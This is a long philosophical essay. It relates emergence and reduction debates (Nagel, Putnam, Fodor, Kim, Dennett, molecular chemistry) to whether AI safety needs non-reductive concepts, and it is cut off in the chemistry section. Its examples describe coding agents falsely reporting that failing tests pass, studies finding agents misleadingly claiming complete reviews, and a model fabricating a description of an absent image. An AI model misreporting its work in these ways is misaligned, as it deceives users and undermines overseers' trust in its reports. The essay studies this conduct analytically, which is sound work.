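# Emergence, reduction and the concepts of AI safety

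## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of its vocabulary comes from descriptions of human beings. Researchers ask whether a model deceives its users, what goals it pursues, and what character training has given it. A model is also a computer program whose every step is arithmetic, and other researchers try to explain it in those terms. Relating the two kinds of description is a version of an old problem in the philosophy of science, which is whether chemistry reduces to physics and biology to chemistry. One science reduces to another if its claims follow from those of the science below. The alternative is that something emerges at the higher level that needs its own concepts. Some people in AI safety draw on this debate to argue that a model's weights and activations,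 the numbers inside it, give no useful reduction of what it does, and that safety therefore needs its own concepts, as chemistry and biology do.

### One false report, described twice

Suppose a programmer uses a large language model, a program that produces text, as a coding agent that can also edit files and run commands. The agent changes some code and runs the tests. One test fails, and the agent receives the failure message. It then writes to the programmer that all tests pass.

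In terms of activations, the event begins when the failure message arrives as tokens, which are short pieces of text. The network turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of multiplications and additions. For the next word, the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. "Pass" gets a higher probability than "fail", and the program prints it. This account can be complete and numerically exact without using the concepts of a test, a user or a falsehood.

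As a lie, the event takes one sentence. The model had evidence that the test failed, and it told its user the opposite.

The example is invented, but false reports are common. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, the developer Holloran (2026) gives an anecdote about two agents that each reported passing tests on the same day. Both changes failed the project's automatic checks within minutes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers gave models transcripts of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. Earlier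 Claude models had left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so much less often, though slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Whether a false report is also a *lie* is a separate question. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the word to any claim of success on a run that re-grading proves a failure, but concedes that this shows only that the report was false, not what the agent knew. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in agents, uses stricter criteria. A test that the agent never saw can establish that the report was false, but the report counts as deception only if the agent had also received evidence of the problem. So the higher-level description includes a claim about the evidence available to the model, and perhaps about what the model represented internally.

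A model's activations may provide evidence about that claim. Anthropic's researchers replaced an image with a placeholder and asked Mythos 5 about the image, and the model described it in detail. The output of a tool that translates activations into short phrases repeatedly described the model as fabricating, though the reply showed no sign of this. Anthropic warns that the tool's output is also sometimes made up.

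*Weights are* numbers set by training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes from a given input using its weights. A simple layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list of numbers, W and b are weights, f is a fixed function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and h is the outgoing list of activations. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for a property of the input or of the computation. A list of four thousand activations is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how far the point lies in a given direction. The position along one direction might indicate whether the text reports an error. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such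 as detecting an error message and making the word "failed" more likely. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that cause it.

Features and circuits are already more abstract descriptions of a model than its raw numbers. A model can therefore be described at more than two levels, and someone who rejects an explanation in terms of individual weights doesn't have to reject one in terms of circuits.

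### Levels, supervenience and coarse-graining

A *level of description* is a set of concepts and regularities for describing a system at one degree of detail, such as that of molecules, cells, or a network's activations. Descriptions at different levels need not compete. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) give the example that a lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, but a lightning strike and a changing climate can both be right. They also report that some philosophers distrust the idea of levels and prefer to talk about scale and about what is made of what. The definition above does not assume that reality itself is layered.

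The minimum connection between levels is *supervenience*, which means that there is no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower level. For example, two screens that show different pictures must differ in at least one pixel. The coding agent's activations could be the same whether its report is true or false, if the message about the test was correct in one case and mistaken in the other. Falsehood therefore supervenes, if on anything, on the activations together with the agent's surroundings, not on the activations alone.

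*Coarse-graining* means grouping many lower-level states into one higher-level state, as temperature does with the countless arrangements of molecules that make a cup of coffee equally hot. Groupings come cheap. Robertson and Wilson point out that dropping a decimal place already yields a coarser description, and nobody learns anything from it. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a condition that separates the interesting groupings from the rest. Let a be the exact state of the molecules, let Φ(a) be the higher-level state to which it belongs, and let E_micro and E_macro be the rules by which each level changes over time. The higher-level theory emerges from the lower one if

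Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a)).

We can find the coffee's temperature ten minutes from now by letting the molecules move and then measuring it, or by measuring it now and applying the law of cooling. If both methods give approximately the same answer, the higher level has workable laws of its own. Most ways of grouping the coffee's molecular states fail this test. For example, if we group them by whether the left half of the cup holds an odd or even number of molecules, the present value is useless for predicting the later one.

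If a grouping passes, its higher-level variable also *screens off* the details below, which means that once you know that variable, knowing the details doesn't improve the prediction. For example, if you know the temperature of the coffee and of the room, learning where each molecule is won't help you predict the cooling any better.

### Reduction, and what it leaves open

*Reduction* is deriving or explaining the claims of one level from those of the level below. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the standard account between the 1930s and the 1970s. His model has two steps. The first connects the terms of the two theories with *bridge laws*, statements that link a higher-level term to lower-level terms. Reduction requires them because the higher-level theory usually contains words that the lower-level theory lacks. The second step derives the higher-level laws from the lower-level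 laws and the bridge laws.

The textbook example is the gas law. Treat a simple gas as N tiny balls bouncing about in a volume V. Mechanics then gives the pressure p through

pV = (2/3)NE,

where E is the average energy of motion of a ball. Temperature appears nowhere in this equation. The bridge law supplies it: E = (3/2)kT, with T the temperature and k a constant. Substitute, and the result is pV = NkT, the law that experimenters had found by measuring gases without looking at molecules at all.

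A Nagelian reduction of lying would need a bridge law of the form "the model is lying if and only if its activations and surroundings are in condition C". It would also need to derive whatever regularities hold about lies from the arithmetic of the network. Supervenience requires only that the lower level determine which reports are lies, and it doesn't provide a definition of lying. Jeremy Butterfield's *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* explains that philosophers widely consider supervenience weaker than Nagel's reduction for this reason, although the two coincide in some circumstances.

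Reduction in this sense is a relation between theories, though people often confuse it with a claim about what exists. Someone can believe that a banknote contains nothing but atoms and still doubt that anyone will derive the theory of inflation from physics. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) distinguishes Weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism (the view that everything is physical), from Strong emergence, which is not. So even if a network contains "only numbers", the theory of its behaviour may not reduce to a theory of the numbers, and a failure to reduce it would not show that the network contains anything else.

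### Strong emergence, weak emergence and autonomy

The entry *Emergent Properties* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emergent things as higher-level things that depend on lower-level ones but are in some way autonomous from them. Accounts differ on how much autonomy emergence requires.

*Strong emergence*, the most demanding concept, applies to a property or law that the lower level does not fix or imply, even in principle. In *Varieties of Emergence*, which he reworked into a much-cited 2006 paper, Chalmers (2002) describes it as the case where no amount of reasoning from the lower-level truths would yield the higher-level ones. His only clear case is consciousness, such as the experience of seeing a ripe tomato. Chalmers argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not work out what it is like to see red. He thinks that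 brain states nevertheless determine conscious states, through additional laws of nature that physics does not contain.

Many philosophers dispute the example. For a science of behaviour, though, the dispute matters less than a distinction Chalmers draws. An emergent *quality*, such as the experience of red, might leave every particle moving just as physics predicts, whereas emergent *behaviour* would make some particles move differently. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for emergent behaviour, though he leaves quantum measurement as a possible case. Carroll and Parola argue that if a system made of electrons behaved in ways that the theory of electrons did not imply even in principle, that theory would be wrong or incomplete. Chalmers also holds that chemistry is not strongly emergent, because a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology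 and economics from the complete physical facts plus the facts about consciousness.

*Weak emergence* is a more modest concept. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines it for a system of many parts whose states change by a known rule. A higher-level state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. Weather is a familiar example, because forecasters predict where a storm will be on Thursday by first computing the weather for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

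Bedau's cleaner case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either living or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. The grid has no other rules. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as the glider, five cells that travel diagonally across the grid for ever. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, produces debris and stray gliders, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow without end is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that this limitation is not specific to humans, since even a calculator of superhuman speed would still have to simulate the pattern. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection to this view, that a definition based on what one can derive concerns our knowledge and not the system itself.

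The label can also confuse readers, because Chalmers uses "weak emergence" for higher-level facts that are *unexpected* given the lower level. Whether a fact is unexpected depends on the observer, which Bedau's condition is meant to avoid. The term is best kept for Bedau's sense.

A level has *explanatory autonomy* if we can explain and predict in its own terms, whether or not we could derive it from a lower level. For example, the temperatures of the coffee and the room explain why the coffee is lukewarm by eleven o'clock, and they would explain it just as well if physicists had a full derivation from the molecules. According to Robertson and Wilson, it is near-orthodoxy among philosophers that the best explanation need not be the most fundamental one. Bedau also allows that a simulation can obscure a simple explanation with accidental detail. We may know every step of how the storm formed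 and still lack a short account of why storms of that kind form.

### The argument for concepts of safety's own

With these terms in place the argument takes three premises:

1. Some sciences have indispensable concepts that do not reduce to the level below.
2. A model's behaviour stands to its weights and activations as those sciences stand to the level below.
3. The harms that AI safety is about belong, as people describe them, to the higher level.
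4. Therefore AI safety needs non-reductive concepts of its own.

A *non-reductive safety concept*, such as deception or reward-seeking, is defined by what a system does and why, not by particular weights or activations. Traits and personas are defined in the same way. A *trait* is a lasting tendency that a model shows across situations, such as honesty or flattery, and a *persona* is a bundle of traits.

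Premise 1 is a claim about the history and philosophy of science. Its defenders point to the shapes of molecules and to genes, and often to *multiple realisation*, the production of one higher-level kind by different lower-level arrangements. Premise 2 extends the conclusion from nature to trained networks by analogy. Premise 3 is easiest to see in how researchers measure harm. For example, the Tara Research Team's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs the agents did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not disclosing that it was incomplete. The finding is about reading, claiming and misleading, which researchers can check in the transcripts without looking inside the network.

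The argument is valid only if "does not reduce" means the same thing throughout, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

A property that is **not derivable even in principle** is strongly emergent. For the coding agent, this would mean that someone with complete knowledge of the weights, the input and the surroundings still could not derive whether the agent would misreport the test.

A property is **weakly emergent** if it can be derived only by running the system. For example, an agent's weights and input determine what it will write, but developers have to run the network to find out. This is a minor problem for any single input, since they can simply run it, but a serious one when they want to know what the agent will write for all the inputs they haven't tried.

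**Derivable but not useful.** A shorter derivation may well exist, but the complaint is that it is still too long to follow or adds nothing to a prediction that the higher-level concept already gives. Usefulness depends on the task, so a derivation that does not help predict the next false report might still be what an engineer needs to remove the cause of such reports.

The conclusion has three versions. The strongest is that higher-level concepts should *replace* mechanistic ones, so that safety researchers would study false reports as false reports and train against them, without needing to study circuits. A milder version is that they should *supplement* mechanistic concepts, so that each kind of evidence can catch what the other misses, as the activation readings may have done with the missing image. The mildest is that they should *guide* the search for mechanisms, as they did in Anthropic's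 monitoring of Mythos 5. The company had to choose dishonesty as a concern before it could train probes (simple detectors that read a property off the activations) to find it and run them over transcripts from training.

How strong a claim a person can defend depends on which sense of "irreducible" they have established. If no derivation exists even in principle, no advance in mechanistic interpretability will supply one, and the case for replacement is strongest. If a derivation exists but takes more effort than it is worth, the case rests on how much effort it takes now, and an easier way of reading activations would weaken that case.

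## Philosophical arguments about whether higher levels can be reduced

Philosophers have argued for half a century about the first premise, that some sciences need irreducible concepts. They have mostly tested it on psychology and economics, but a physicist wrote one of its best-known defences.

### Anderson: taking things apart and putting them together

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972), a solid-state physicist, fully accepted the reductionist view that one set of fundamental laws controls all ordinary matter, including brains. But he objected when some of his colleagues inferred from this that only people who study those laws do fundamental work, and that everyone else merely applies it.

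We may be able to take any system apart and find nothing in it that breaks the laws of physics, but it doesn't follow that we could reconstruct the system from those laws. He called the idea that we could the "constructionist" hypothesis. He argued that it fails because large collections of particles have properties that nobody would guess from the behaviour of a few, and researchers need new concepts to describe them. He concluded that chemistry is not just applied physics, nor psychology just applied biology.

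Anderson's simplest example is ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom above three positively charged hydrogens. But the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. The only state that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, which has no negative end. Hydrogen phosphide, about twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The laws governing all three molecules are the same for left and right, but the sugar stays either left-handed or right-handed, so its structure has less symmetry than those laws. Anderson challenged readers to predict ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without first picturing the pyramid.

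The obvious reply is that physicists did eventually explain these phenomena using lower-level laws. By Anderson's own figures, they had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, some 30 years before anyone did. His examples therefore show that a derivation can be very hard to find, not that none exists.

One of Anderson's remarks seems to go further. A rotating nucleus has a sharply defined shape only if we treat it as having infinitely many particles, so to derive the shape we would have to solve the problem for infinitely many particles and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus. Anderson called both steps impossible. But reductions within physics are usually only approximate. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, gives the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from Newton's only roughly, and only if the central mass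 is much larger than the others. If that counts as a reduction, an approximate derivation of the shape of a nucleus should count as well.

Anderson's point about the order of discovery survives this reply. In his examples the higher-level idea came first and told physicists what to derive.

### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted to show that even a successful derivation can fail to explain. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes his example of a board with two holes, one a circle an inch across and the other a square with one-inch sides. The question is why a rigid cube measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

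The cubical peg fits through the square hole because it is narrower than the hole, but it doesn't fit through the round hole because its diagonal is longer than the circle is wide. Putnam allowed that someone might derive the same result from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and board. He argued that this derivation would still be either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it buries the two relevant facts in a mass of irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs of any rigid material, and Putnam held that a more general explanation is objectively better.

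Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It is a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since the colour has no effect. The particles, however, do stop the peg. A long account of them may bore us, but our boredom doesn't make it any less of an explanation.

Sober also denies that an explanation is better just because it is more general. Scientists look for depth as well as breadth, and he thinks the choice between them is a matter of taste. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer through either of two ingredients, and each cigarette contains only one of them. The explanation "she smoked" covers every case. But suppose that 20% of the people who inhale the first ingredient get cancer, that 5% of those who inhale the second do, and that the two kinds of cigarette are equally common. (These numbers are invented and are not Sober's.) The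 12.5% risk for smokers in general is then only an average of two different risks. The ingredients might also produce different tumours that need different treatments. Sober suggests that cancer research may have benefited from oncologists never taking up Putnam's argument.

In the terms introduced earlier, smoking does not screen off the details in this case, whereas the shape of the peg does, at least while peg and board stay rigid. Putnam chose an example in which the details make no difference to the outcome, and his argument applies only to cases that share this feature.

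The higher level is not always the more general one, either. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) compares two explanations of a computer's errors. A fault in the program explains the error on every machine that runs it, whatever the hardware. But a description of the hardware explains errors caused by vibration, which the program can't explain, and it applies to machines that run quite different programs.

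### Fodor on money

Some reductions are easy because each higher-level term matches one lower-level term. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of a cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. If we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate and sourness with hydrogen ions, it follows from chemistry that the mixture gives off carbon dioxide.

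In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that most sciences are not like this. His example is Gresham's law in economics, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. These exchanges presumably have nothing in common physically that would interest a physicist.

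Fodor uses "kind" to mean roughly a class that appears in the laws of some science, and he admits that this makes kinds and laws depend on each other.

1. To reduce economics to physics, we must link each economic kind to a physical kind by a bridge law, as in Nagel's model.
2. Monetary exchanges share no physical kind. The only physical description that covers them all is a list: x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ.
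3. A mixed list of this sort is not itself a physical kind, so the statement containing it is not a law.
4. Therefore economics does not reduce to physics, even though every single monetary exchange is a physical event.

Fodor supports the third step with an analogy. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. Joining these laws with "or" gives the statement that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. This statement is true but adds nothing to the two laws, and Fodor doubts that it is itself a law.

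Fodor also uses the argument to explain why higher-level laws have exceptions. Suppose that nearly every physical arrangement that counts as an S₁ leads to one that counts as an S₂, but a few do not. Then "S₁ brings about S₂" is a useful law with exceptions, and we must look to the lower level to explain them. Fodor thought that reduction should aim to describe the mechanisms by which events obey higher-level laws. He rejected only the demand that the two vocabularies match, and people who cite him against mechanistic research tend to leave this out.

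The third step is the weak one. Sober points out that the lower-level laws and the lists together imply the higher-level law. If each Pᵢ on the list for S₁ leads to something on the list for S₂, then S₁ leads to S₂. He finds the law less mysterious when he looks at this derivation, even though it contains "or". Besides, a law that water boils above 100°C is a good law, and it already covers 101°C or 102°C or any higher temperature. Fodor could answer that the water boils by the same process each time, while beads and cheques work by different processes. Sober grants the difference but doesn't see why it prevents a list from appearing in a law.

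According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, several philosophers of science have noted that temperature, the textbook case of reduction, has different realisations too. In a gas, temperature is average molecular energy. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, it is a different quantity, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. If physicists can reduce temperature one kind of matter at a time, then multiple realisation doesn't prevent reduction, though it may mean that we need several reductions.

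### Kim on jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that a mixed list makes a bad kind, and uses this to argue against Fodor. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examine a million pieces of jade, find that all are green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. "All jade is green" looked like one well-supported law, but it combines two claims, and we have excellent evidence for the one about jadeite and none for the one about nephrite.

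Kim says that a proper law lets us project from observed cases to new ones, but that a mixed list, such as "arthritis or lupus", does not. If it did, we could support any claim without relevant evidence. In Block's medical version, evidence that a drug helps people with arthritis would also support the claim that it helps people with arthritis or lupus, and so the claim that it helps people with lupus.

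Now suppose that one type of brain state produces pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Then, by the laws of nature, something is in pain exactly when it is in one of these three states. If the list of three is too mixed to support projections, pain seems to be too. For example, suppose psychologists have shown that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This happens because of how the human brain works. A Martian brain works differently, so we would have little reason to expect the rule to hold for Martians.

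Fodor therefore faces a dilemma. If the list is a respectable kind, pain can be reduced to it. If it isn't, pain isn't a respectable kind either, and there is no general science of pain. Kim takes the second option. He replaces the single reduction with *local reductions*, whose bridge laws have the form "if x belongs to structure type S, then x is in pain if and only if x is in state P". Psychology is divided into human psychology, reptile psychology and so on, and each reduces to its own physical theory. These structure types might be very narrow. Kim concedes that if brains differed enough from person to person, looking for the neural basis of mental states would not be worthwhile, although each person's psychology would still be reducible to that person's brain.

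Block thinks Kim goes too far, and gives a reason to expect that the same psychological law will often hold for different mechanisms. Anything that can think needs a lot of structure, and there may not be many ways to build it. Natural selection, learning and design push different systems towards similar solutions. Eyes that evolved separately resemble each other because each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Jadeite and nephrite, by contrast, are both called jade because they happen to look alike. Systems that do the same difficult job under the same constraints are alike because of those constraints, so what we learn about one may also hold for another.

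I find this the most useful exchange in the whole debate, because it makes the argument depend on evidence. 

Multiple realisation alone doesn't make a higher level autonomous. The different realisations must also behave alike in the respects that the higher-level science studies, and researchers have to check this case by case.

### How common is multiple realisation?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that true multiple realisation is much rarer than philosophers assume, which challenges a premise that everyone discussed above takes for granted. They say most of the standard examples show only that things of one kind can differ, which is true of every kind. Shapiro had earlier used corkscrews to make the point. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not different realisations of the same kind, because colour plays no part in pulling corks. A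 steel one and an aluminium one probably aren't either, if all that matters is that both are rigid. A corkscrew with two levers and one that the user simply pulls are better candidates, because they remove the cork in different ways.

So a difference between two systems counts only if they differ in how they do whatever makes them members of the same higher-level kind. This makes the claim harder to establish for minds. Putnam's original case was that humans, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain despite having very different brains, but they may have different states that we loosely call by one word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale on how neuroscientists study vision. Neuroscientists can learn about human sight from macaques because the two species process visual information in much the same way. If mechanisms varied as freely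 as Putnam supposed, this method should have failed.

Some philosophers cite the brain's plasticity as evidence for multiple realisation, because the brain can recover a function after an injury by using different tissue. Defenders of reduction answer that the recovered function is often worse than the original, so it may not be quite the same function. Multiple realisation may still happen, but we can't assume it just because two systems are made of different materials.

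### The exclusion argument

Kim also developed, over many years, a more aggressive argument about what higher-level states can cause. Suppose a woman has a headache and reaches for an aspirin.

1. Her headache depends on a state of her brain, but is not identical to it.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The movement of her arm is a physical event, so some physical state, presumably the brain state, is sufficient to cause it.
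4. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in special cases such as two marksmen hitting the same man at once.
5. Headaches and brain states are not like the two marksmen. It would be absurd if every action were a coincidence of that kind.
6. Therefore the headache does not cause her arm to move, unless it is identical to the brain state after all.

If the argument works, it applies to every higher-level state that is distinct from the states below it, not only to headaches. The coding agent's dishonesty, if distinct from its activations, would cause none of its behaviour, because the activations would already cause all of it. In the 1992 paper, Kim defends a related principle, that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. He argues that denying this means believing in powers that emerge "magically" at the higher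 level.

Most of the replies dispute step 4. Stephen Yablo's reply, in *Mental Causation* (1992), uses the example of a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning its being red did not cause it. Yet red seems a better candidate for the cause than scarlet, because she would still have pecked if the triangle had been crimson, but not if it had not been red at all. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the exact shade made no difference, and "coloured" is not specific enough, since she ignores blue triangles. Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than that.

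The *interventionist* account of causation, which James Woodward did most to develop, leads to a similar result. X is a cause of Y if some intervention that changes X would thereby change Y. On this view a sufficient condition is not yet a cause in the full sense. We want to know what we could change to get a different result. Christian List and Peter Menzies, in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turned the idea into two conditions. C makes the difference to E if

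- E would occur if C did, and
- E would not occur if C did not.

Red passes both tests for Sophie. Scarlet fails the second, because the most likely alternative to a scarlet triangle is a triangle in some other red, which she would also peck at. So the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one, the opposite of what Kim concluded. If the trainer had rewarded Sophie only for pecking at scarlet, scarlet would pass and red would fail, because she would not peck at a crimson triangle. List and Menzies conclude that whether exclusion runs upwards, downwards or not at all depends on the facts of the case.

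This answer removes the general argument that higher levels can never cause anything. One difficulty is that we cannot change a higher-level state while holding everything below it fixed, as a controlled experiment would normally require. Sober makes the same point about the peg, arguing that it makes no sense to ask what would happen if its dimensions were different but all its particles were where they are. Interventionists respond that the requirement to hold other causes fixed was never meant to cover what the higher-level state consists of. That seems reasonable, but it adds to the theory, and a follower of Kim can object that it assumes what Kim denies.

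Sober's cigarette example also shows the limits of the reply. If one ingredient is four times as dangerous as the other, replacing the first with the second changes the risk, so the ingredient makes a difference too. The higher-level cause is the sole difference-maker only where changing the lower-level details would not change the effect.

### Dennett's real patterns

Fodor and Kim argue about whether higher-level kinds are real kinds. Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), proposes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. This test for being real needs neither laws nor bridge laws.

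He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots each. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, which produces a line of black squares. It then flips some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. If the program has flipped only 1% of them, we can instead write "black squares, except at these nine places". Each place takes ten digits to specify, so the description needs about 90 digits plus a short rule. With a quarter of the dots flipped, listing the exceptions takes more digits than listing every dot. But we can still say "black squares" and be wrong about only one dot in four, which is a lot better than guessing. With half the dots flipped, the squares are gone, and describing them doesn't help predict any dot.

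The same tradeoff appears in the Game of Life. Computing every cell gives an exact prediction, but someone who recognizes a glider can predict where it will be in a thousand steps with almost no effort, as long as it doesn't run into something. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort. We predict what people will do by considering what they want and what they think is true. These predictions are right often enough to be useful, and we could never do as well by tracking people's neurons.

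This view is attractive, and it appeals to nothing beyond the dots. It is also permissive. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple but often wrong, the other complicated but more accurate, and Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which is the real one. The tolerable error rate depends on what the prediction is for. "This agent reports its work honestly" might be an excellent summary of ten thousand sessions but useless to someone who has to prevent the three in which it lies. As Fodor saw, we have to look at the lower level when there are exceptions.

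Sober also objects that arguments of this general type don't establish what Fodor and Putnam claimed, which is that the lower level could not *explain* something. To say that the higher level "captures a pattern" is only to say that it describes something the lower level does not. For example, physics might explain every transaction even if it had no word for money.

### Which kind of irreducibility?

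Putnam grants at the outset that the higher-level fact about his peg can be derived from the lower-level description, so the example supports only the most modest sense of "irreducible", in which the derivation is possible but not useful. Proportionality and Dennett's patterns support the same sense, since both are reasons to prefer the shorter description even when the longer one is available. These arguments support explanatory autonomy, which is worth having but can disappear when the task changes.

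Like Putnam, Fodor allows a physical explanation for each case and rules out only a single tidy bridge law. He also makes a claim that seems stronger, that the special sciences exist because of how the world is put together and not because neurons are hard to see. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, argues that Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about what there is, and that the second is immensely implausible. On the first, more plausible reading, Fodor's position is close to Putnam's.

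Anderson's view is the closest to weak emergence, since he doubts that anyone could work upwards from the laws without help. But Bedau's definition requires that step-by-step simulation be the only way to derive the result, and Anderson doesn't show this. Physicists found shorter derivations once they had the right concept.

None of these arguments needs strong emergence, and most of them are hard to combine with it. People who argue from multiple realisation normally assume that the physical facts at a moment fix the higher-level facts at that moment. Sober proves that this has a consequence:

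Pr(later event | physical facts now, higher-level facts now) = Pr(later event | physical facts now).

Someone who knew all the physical facts could not predict anything better by also learning the higher-level facts. The complete lower-level description therefore always screens off the higher-level one, however many ways the higher level can be physically realised. The reverse is true only in some cases, so anyone who defends a concept as irreducible has to show that it is true for that concept.

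## Case evidence from chemistry: molecular structure and quantum mechanics

Molecular shape is a good test of the claim that some sciences need irreducible concepts, because scientists know both the chemistry and the underlying physics well. Chemists have used structural formulas since the nineteenth century, and physicists can write the Schrödinger equation for any molecule in one line.

### From Broad to Dirac

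The philosopher C. D. Broad used chemistry as an example of emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He argued that someone who knew everything about silver and chlorine separately, and about every other compound that either forms, still could not deduce the properties of silver chloride and would have to examine a sample. He added that this was true only as far as anyone then knew.

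Two years later the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to a pair of hydrogen atoms. They found that if the two electrons have opposite spins, the energy of the pair falls as the atoms approach and is lowest at a particular distance, so the atoms stay together. Their method gives only about two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond, but it derives the bond from physical law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes the physicist Paul Dirac's 1929 remark that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were now "completely known", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

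Dirac therefore claimed that chemistry is derivable in principle, but admitted that nobody could derive most of it in practice. He had little evidence beyond very small systems. A hydrogen molecule has a length but no other shape, and much of chemistry depends on shape.

### What the equation contains

A quantum description of a molecule starts from its *Hamiltonian*, H, a mathematical expression for its total energy. Solving the Schrödinger equation, HΨ = EΨ, gives the energies E that the molecule can have and a *wavefunction* Ψ for each. A wavefunction assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the particles, and the square of that number's size gives the probability of finding the particles in that arrangement. The solutions to this equation are *stationary states*, in which the probabilities don't change over time. The one with the lowest energy is the *ground state*.

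Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, write out the Hamiltonian of a molecule in five terms:

H = T_N + T_e + V_NN + V_ee + V_eN.

T_N and T_e are the kinetic energies of the nuclei and the electrons. A particle of mass m and momentum p contributes p²/2m. The other terms are the repulsion between nuclei, the repulsion between electrons, and the attraction between electrons and nuclei. Two particles with charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance d contribute q₁q₂/(4πε₀d), where ε₀ is a constant. To write the terms for a given molecule, we need to know how many particles of each type it has and their masses and charges, but not which atoms are bonded to which.

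Ethanol and dimethyl ether show why this is a problem. Each has two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons, so their Hamiltonians are identical. But they are *isomers*, meaning that their atoms are arranged differently. In ethanol the carbons are next to each other and the oxygen is at one end, with a hydrogen attached. In dimethyl ether the oxygen is between the carbons. Ethanol is a liquid that boils at 78°C, and dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature.

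The two substances can still differ in quantum mechanics, because a Hamiltonian specifies the particles and how they interact, and two molecules with the same Hamiltonian can have different wavefunctions. Similarly, the glider and the R pentomino follow the same rule in the Game of Life but differ because their cells start in different states. The main question is whether we can derive the molecules' shapes from the Hamiltonian without first assuming them.

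### The symmetry problem

The V terms depend only on distances, so the Hamiltonian stays the same if we rotate the whole molecule, reflect it in a mirror, or swap two identical nuclei. The ground state has these symmetries too, but many real molecules do not.

Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, uses the example of hydrogen chloride, a molecule with one end more negative than the other. This asymmetry in charge helps to explain why it is an acid, but in any stationary state its average is exactly zero. Part of this puzzle has a simple explanation. The average is zero because the molecule is equally likely to point in any direction, which is compatible with one end being more negative.

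Handedness is harder to explain away. Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and chemists always find one or the other. If L and R are the wavefunctions of the two forms, the ground state is

(L + R)/√2,

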